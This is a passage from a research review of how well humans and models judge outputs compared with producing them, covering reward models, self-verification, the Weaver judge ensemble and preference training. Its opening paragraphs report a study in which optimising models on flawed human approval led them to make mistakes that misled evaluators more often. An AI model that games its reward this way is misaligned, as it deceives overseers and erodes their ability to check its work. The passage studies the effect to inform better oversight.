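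When the team rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often. So the flawed reward was a large part of the cause, not reinforcement learning alone. The result also means that the gap between judging and producing isn't fixed for a given task. People may judge a model's work well at first, then get worse at it as training removes the mistakes they can see.

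The models were small even for 2024, and the time limits were short. An evaluator with an hour and a debugger would surely have caught more of the faulty programs, but developers who need cheap comparisons collect quick judgements.

### People working with newer models

More recent studies have mostly tested whether AI help makes people too trusting. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts in cases where an AI assistant was unsure. Showing them only the evidence the assistant had found raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the assistant's verdict was right. When its verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without, not a significant difference. Some other kinds of help raised accuracy more when the assistant was right but lowered it when the assistant was wrong, so they produced no overall gain.

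*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also looked at cases where the AI had low confidence. Showing people the model's leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on the 46 items the model had got right, but by a non-significant 5.3 points on the 76 it had got wrong. The answers therefore helped least where a human correction would have been most useful. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which studied people overseeing an AI that was usually right, likewise found that it is hard to help judges who can already see the AI's answer.

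Assistance worked better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), where people checked whether court filings met legal requirements. With an AI assistant, they were 5.3 points more accurate and took about 26% less time. However, nobody had optimised the filings against the reviewers.

None of these four studies trained a model on its judges' approval, so they don't show how large Wen and colleagues' effect would be with a current model. They do suggest that, when collecting expensive comparisons, it is better to give labellers evidence to check before giving them a verdict.

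### Models selecting their own answers

Song and colleagues measured whether a language model can improve its answers by judging them itself. They sampled 128 answers to each question, had the same model score them, and kept those that scored well. The gap is the accuracy of the answers kept minus the accuracy of all the answers. Because a model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, they also calculated a relative gap for each question and averaged the results:

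$$\text{relative gap}=\frac{\text{accuracy after filtering}-\text{accuracy before}}{1-\text{accuracy before}}$$

An improvement from 60% to 70% and one from 90% to 92.5% both give a relative gap of 25%.

On school and competition maths, almost no way of judging helped the smallest models, even though they answered some questions correctly. For larger models, the relative gap grew roughly in line with the logarithm of pretraining compute under some ways of judging, such as having the model reason and then give a score out of ten. The absolute gap showed no such trend.

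The team then paired judges with answers from other models. Larger judges produced larger gains on the same answers, but the same judge produced smaller gains as the model giving the answers became more capable. A reward model that is kept fixed may therefore help less as the policy improves.

The gap also varied greatly between tasks. These are the results for Qwen2 models on trivia questions and on sudoku puzzles with a four-by-four grid:

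| Parameters | Trivia accuracy | Gain from filtering | Sudoku accuracy | Gain from filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 points | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 points | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

Complexity theory would suggest a large gap between judging and producing on sudoku, since finished grids are easy to check. Only the largest models had a gap, and it was very large. Song and colleagues suspect that pretraining includes plenty of worked maths but little sudoku checking, so smaller models can't follow the rules well enough to benefit. On trivia, they expected little gain because a model that lacks a fact can't use it to produce or check an answer.

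Repeating the process soon stopped helping. When the team trained each model on its own filtered answers, the gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds, and the answers became less varied. A model seems able to improve only a limited amount from its own judgement before it needs information from elsewhere.

### Facts and near misses

The trivia result appears to conflict with newer work. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found in *The Future of Facts* that models often recognise facts they can't recall. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them. The models learned to tell true statements from false ones before they could supply the answers. When the team then trained them on unrelated facts, their ability to answer collapsed, while their ability to judge declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

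The same pattern appeared in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 on stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the correct score 50% of the time. When a user proposed a score, it accepted the correct one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time, for an average accuracy of 84%. Some of those judgments could have been lucky guesses. A model that guessed at random whenever it couldn't tell would reach 84% by being able to tell in 68% of cases, which reduces the advantage of judging over producing from 34 percentage points to 18. The models could neither produce nor judge facts that appear very rarely in public text, and could do both for very common ones, so the gap was largest for facts in between.

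The source of the wrong answers probably explains much of the conflict with Song and colleagues' results. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers to be judged, whereas Song and colleagues had each model judge its own answers. A model that misremembers a score as 98 to 91 will tend to give that score and then approve it.

If so, a judge should help most when its mistakes differ from the policy's. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared 37 models and found that selection worked better when the judge came from a different model family, and that the benefit shrank as the two models became more similar. Extra training in reasoning made models worse at improving their own answers but better at improving answers from other families. The gains were largest in maths and logic.

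Models can also fail at recognising facts. When Davidson and colleagues changed the answer to an invented fact and trained on the new version, models gave the new answer but also accepted the old one. Current models made a related mistake on music charts. They rejected wrong songs picked at random from the top ten more often than wrong songs that had held the same chart position a week earlier or later. A reward model trained on old comparisons might similarly keep approving outdated answers.

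The models of 2023 had much more trouble with wrong answers that were nearly right. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, for tasks such as dialogue, summaries and common sense. It measured how often people accepted a written response as correct, and how often a model or person could pick the right response from several candidates. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the models did better than people at writing and worse at choosing. When GPT-4 had to pick the right summary of a news article, it scored 100% if the alternatives were off topic and 19% if they were subtly wrong. People were accurate with both kinds of alternatives.

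The models were weaker judges than one would expect of people who write as well, so a developer can't infer that a model judges summaries well because it writes good ones. This doesn't mean that GPT-4 was better at writing summaries than at judging them in absolute terms. Many different summaries are acceptable when a model writes one, but only one candidate is right when it has to choose, and the researchers designed the others to be tempting.

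### Combining weak judges

If judges make different mistakes, a group may do better than any one of them. Weaver, a system built by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, combines 33 reward models and prompted language models. It discards the least useful judges, turns each remaining judge's scores into votes for or against an answer, and gives more weight to the more accurate judges.

The difficulty is to estimate each judge's accuracy without knowing which answers are right. Weaver does this from how often the judges agree. Let p be the share of answers that are correct, which the team estimated from a labelled 1% of the data. Let aᵢ be the chance that judge i approves a correct answer and bᵢ the chance that it approves an incorrect one. If two judges make their mistakes independently,

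$$P(i\text{ and }j\text{ both approve})=p\,a_i a_j+(1-p)\,b_i b_j$$

We can count the left side directly. Many pairs of judges provide enough equations to estimate every a and b, and Bayes' rule then gives the probability that each answer is correct.

The table shows average accuracy on maths problems and three sets of exam questions. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question. The last column is for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

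| Method of choosing | Average | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% | 42.9% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% | 47.4% |
| Highest-ranked single reward model | 72.7% | 49.7% |
| Plain average of ten reward models | 69.1% | 41.3% |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 72.1% |
| Perfect choice | 91.9% | 81.0% |

The single reward model fell 19.2 points short of a perfect choice, while Weaver fell 4.2 points short. The plain average did hardly better than taking the first answer, so the weighting mattered. The team also trained a model with only 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's verdicts, and it kept about 98% of Weaver's performance on held-out questions from the same tests. Once good labels exist, a judge can therefore be far smaller than the model it judges, at least on familiar kinds of question.

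These results need some caution. The exam questions are multiple-choice, so among 100 attempts, one will often reach the right option through bad reasoning. Also, one refinement the team explored groups questions by the observed share of correct answers, which a developer couldn't calculate without an answer key. As with EM Posterior, shared blind spots make the method more confident in wrong answers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found diminishing returns from adding judges, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions.

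### Learning the reward first

The gap between judging and producing may also explain why reward models are useful. Developers can train a policy directly on comparisons, using direct preference optimisation, or they can fit a reward model to the comparisons first and train the policy on its scores. The reward model contains no information beyond what is in the comparisons. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that both routes lead to the same policy under ideal conditions, but in practice using a reward model usually works better.

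Their explanation is that the reward is often simpler than the policy. In a maze, a few examples may teach a model that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while walking the maze requires knowing which way to turn at every point. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simpler functions. Fitting the reward first therefore narrows the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas direct training has to search all policies.

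The team compared the two routes on Stiennon and colleagues' summaries, keeping the starting model, the comparisons and the training algorithm the same. For the reward-model route, they sampled 25 summaries of each post and trained the policy to prefer the highest-scoring summary to the lowest-scoring one. With GPT-4o as the judge, the reward-model route won by about 10 to 12 points, and the lead stayed about the same when the team used less of the data. Nearly tripling the number of posts used to train the policy added almost nothing, which suggests that the advantage didn't come just from having more examples.

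If the explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when the reward is no simpler than the policy. Swamy and colleagues first tested this by making the policy simpler. They asked for summaries of only two words, and the advantage shrank to about one point at most. They then made the reward more complicated by using ROUGE-L, a score that roughly counts how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference, and the reward model brought no advantage. To predict that score exactly, a reward model would have to know the reference for every post, and a policy with the same knowledge could copy it.

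Both results fit the hypothesis, but other explanations are possible. Two-word summaries leave less room for improvement by any method. A reward model that would have to memorise thousands of references may just be inaccurate, and an inaccurate reward model won't help a policy, whichever of the two is more complex. Razin and colleagues' Hamiltonian-cycle experiment is also evidence against a stronger version of the hypothesis, that a policy used as a reward model must learn to produce good outputs in order to recognise them.

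Swamy and colleagues found further evidence that summaries are easier to judge than to write. In best-of-n sampling, reward models much smaller than the policy did almost as well as those the same size as the policy, and larger ones did no better. Creative writing may be different, since Raychev and colleagues found that larger judges trained better story-writing policies.

### Where each claim has support

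Good evidence shows that people need less time or skill to judge than to produce short summaries and professional work of the kind in GDPval, where experts compare outputs in a fraction of the time it takes to make them. But Wen and colleagues' evaluators judged programs and answers about long passages quickly and were often wrong, most of all after the model had trained on an imitation of their judgements.

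There is good evidence that judging takes models less capability or data than producing does in summarisation, and in maths and logic once the judge is large enough to follow the reasoning. This also holds for facts that a model has seen a moderate number of times, provided the wrong answers come from a source other than that model. It does not hold for models checking their own trivia answers, and most of the models that Song and colleagues tested couldn't benefit from checking a small sudoku. For taste and style, the results depend on whose preferences are used as the reference.

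There is much less evidence that judges stay accurate further from their training cases. Recognition of facts survived further training better than recall did, but forgetting old facts is a different problem from judging harder cases. Sun, Yu and colleagues' reward models transferred fairly well to somewhat harder maths and programming problems. No comparable measurement exists for research plans, large codebases or other work that people judge badly.
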